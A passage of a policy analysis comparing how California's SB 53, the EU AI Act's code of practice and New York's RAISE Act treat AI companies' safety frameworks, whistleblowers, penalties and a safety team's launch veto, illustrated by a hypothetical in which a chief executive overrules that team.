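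The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its use of outside assessors and the internal governance that ensures it follows its own procedures. The law does not specify the form of that governance or require an insulated safety team. But if a company's framework requires such a team to approve every launch, launching without that approval violates the law.

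If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

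SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception applies only to statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework cannot use it as a defense for that failure.

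The ban could give the White House accord some legal force. If one of the six companies falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards against biological weapons, California could sue over the statement, even though nobody can sue over the accord itself. As in the Standard & Poor's case, a specific claim would be much easier to prove false than a general boast about safety.

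The state will probably need employees to tell it about violations. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. It must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share reports with its directors every quarter.

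If the framework promised a safety team a veto, these protections would let an engineer on that team report it as a violation when management overruled her objection. She would not have to show that the model was dangerous, and her report would be exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about such reports each year, so outsiders should at least learn whether anyone is using the channel.

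Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to cut this maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception. The smallest companies that the main duties cover have revenue of $500 million a year, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear. Vague wording makes that harder to settle.

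A company may also put its strongest promises in a document other than the one it writes to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a promise about safety staff appears only in the policy, the state would probably have to rely on the ban on false statements to enforce it.

### The European code of practice

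The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

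The code covers a company's organisation in more detail than SB 53 does. Its eighth commitment requires a signatory to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk and who checks that the risk is managed adequately. The results of the checks must go to the board or an equivalent body, but as Gomez and colleagues explain, the company can choose how to organise and staff the checking. It could, for example, use an internal audit department.

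Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of what would indicate one: staff who assess risks have enough independence to judge them without bias, people can challenge decisions, the company does not retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities, and staff report in an anonymous survey that they feel comfortable raising concerns. No other current commitment by AI companies comes as close to describing independence in practice. But these are only examples, so a company that lacked one would not automatically be in breach.

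Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. The public may see only a summary. Since August 2026 the commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine companies for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the code alone. If a company took away its safety staff's independence, regulators could treat this as evidence that it was managing risk badly, but they would still have to show that it had failed in a duty under the act.

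### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

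As in California, breaking a promise of independence violates the law only if the company wrote the promise into its framework. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York will have staff whose regular job is to read the frameworks.

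The act has no whistleblower rules of its own. New York's general employment law protects workers who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety, but it does not require an AI company to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

### A launch the safety team refused

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $10 billion has signed both the accord and the European code. The company states in its framework that it will release no model without the safety team's approval. In April 2027 the team refuses to approve a model because it has not finished testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The chief executive releases the model anyway. Nobody is hurt, and the report the company publishes with the model summarises the finished tests but does not mention the refusal.

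| | Is overruling the team a breach? | Who might find out | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, since it gives the team no veto | The auditor and the board committee | None |
| SB 53 | Yes, because the framework required approval | California's attorney general, probably from an employee | $1 million per violation |
| EU code and AI Act | Not in itself, but releasing the model with the tests unfinished could be | The AI Office, if it asks for the records | $300 million |
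| RAISE Act | Yes, for the same reason as in California | New York's new office, probably from an employee | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

None of the four requires the company to tell the public that the team refused. Under the accord, the auditor would discover the refusal only if it looked at release decisions as well as technical safeguards. The auditor would then tell the board committee, which could demand that the company finish the tests but would not have to disclose anything. California's incident reporting rules would not help either, because they mostly cover events that have already caused harm.

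California's attorney general could bring a second claim, that the report misled readers by leaving out the refusal. The company would reply that the law requires only summaries, and a court would have to decide. The state's case would be much easier if the report had said that the company followed its framework. Either way, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the company earns in less than an hour at $10 billion a year. The fine would hardly influence a decision about when to launch. A lawsuit could still force the company to hand over the team's written objection, which might do more damage than the fine.

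European regulators would ask whether the company had properly assessed the risk before it released the model, more than who overruled whom. The team's refusal would be strong evidence that it had not. If the team had finished its tests and objected on weaker grounds, the chief executive might have had good reasons to disagree, and the company might have complied with the AI Act while still violating its framework in California.

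If one sentence of the framework were changed so that the safety team advised and the chief executive decided, overruling the team would not violate either state's requirement to follow the framework. Companies often write their frameworks this way. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues studied, OpenAI left all final decisions to its leadership, and Anthropic left them to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

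But suppose the chief executive had also told an interviewer that the safety team "can block any launch". That would have been untrue when he said it. California could treat it as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and he would struggle to show that he reasonably believed it, because the company's framework gave him the final decision.

The state would have a weaker case if the team did have a veto when he gave the interview, but the company never wrote that veto into the framework and removed it a year later. A sincere promise does not become a false statement when it is later broken. The company would risk a violation only if it kept saying the team could block launches.

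A company could avoid all this by deleting the safety team's veto from its framework before the next launch. In California it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so anyone who compared the two versions would see that the team had lost its veto.
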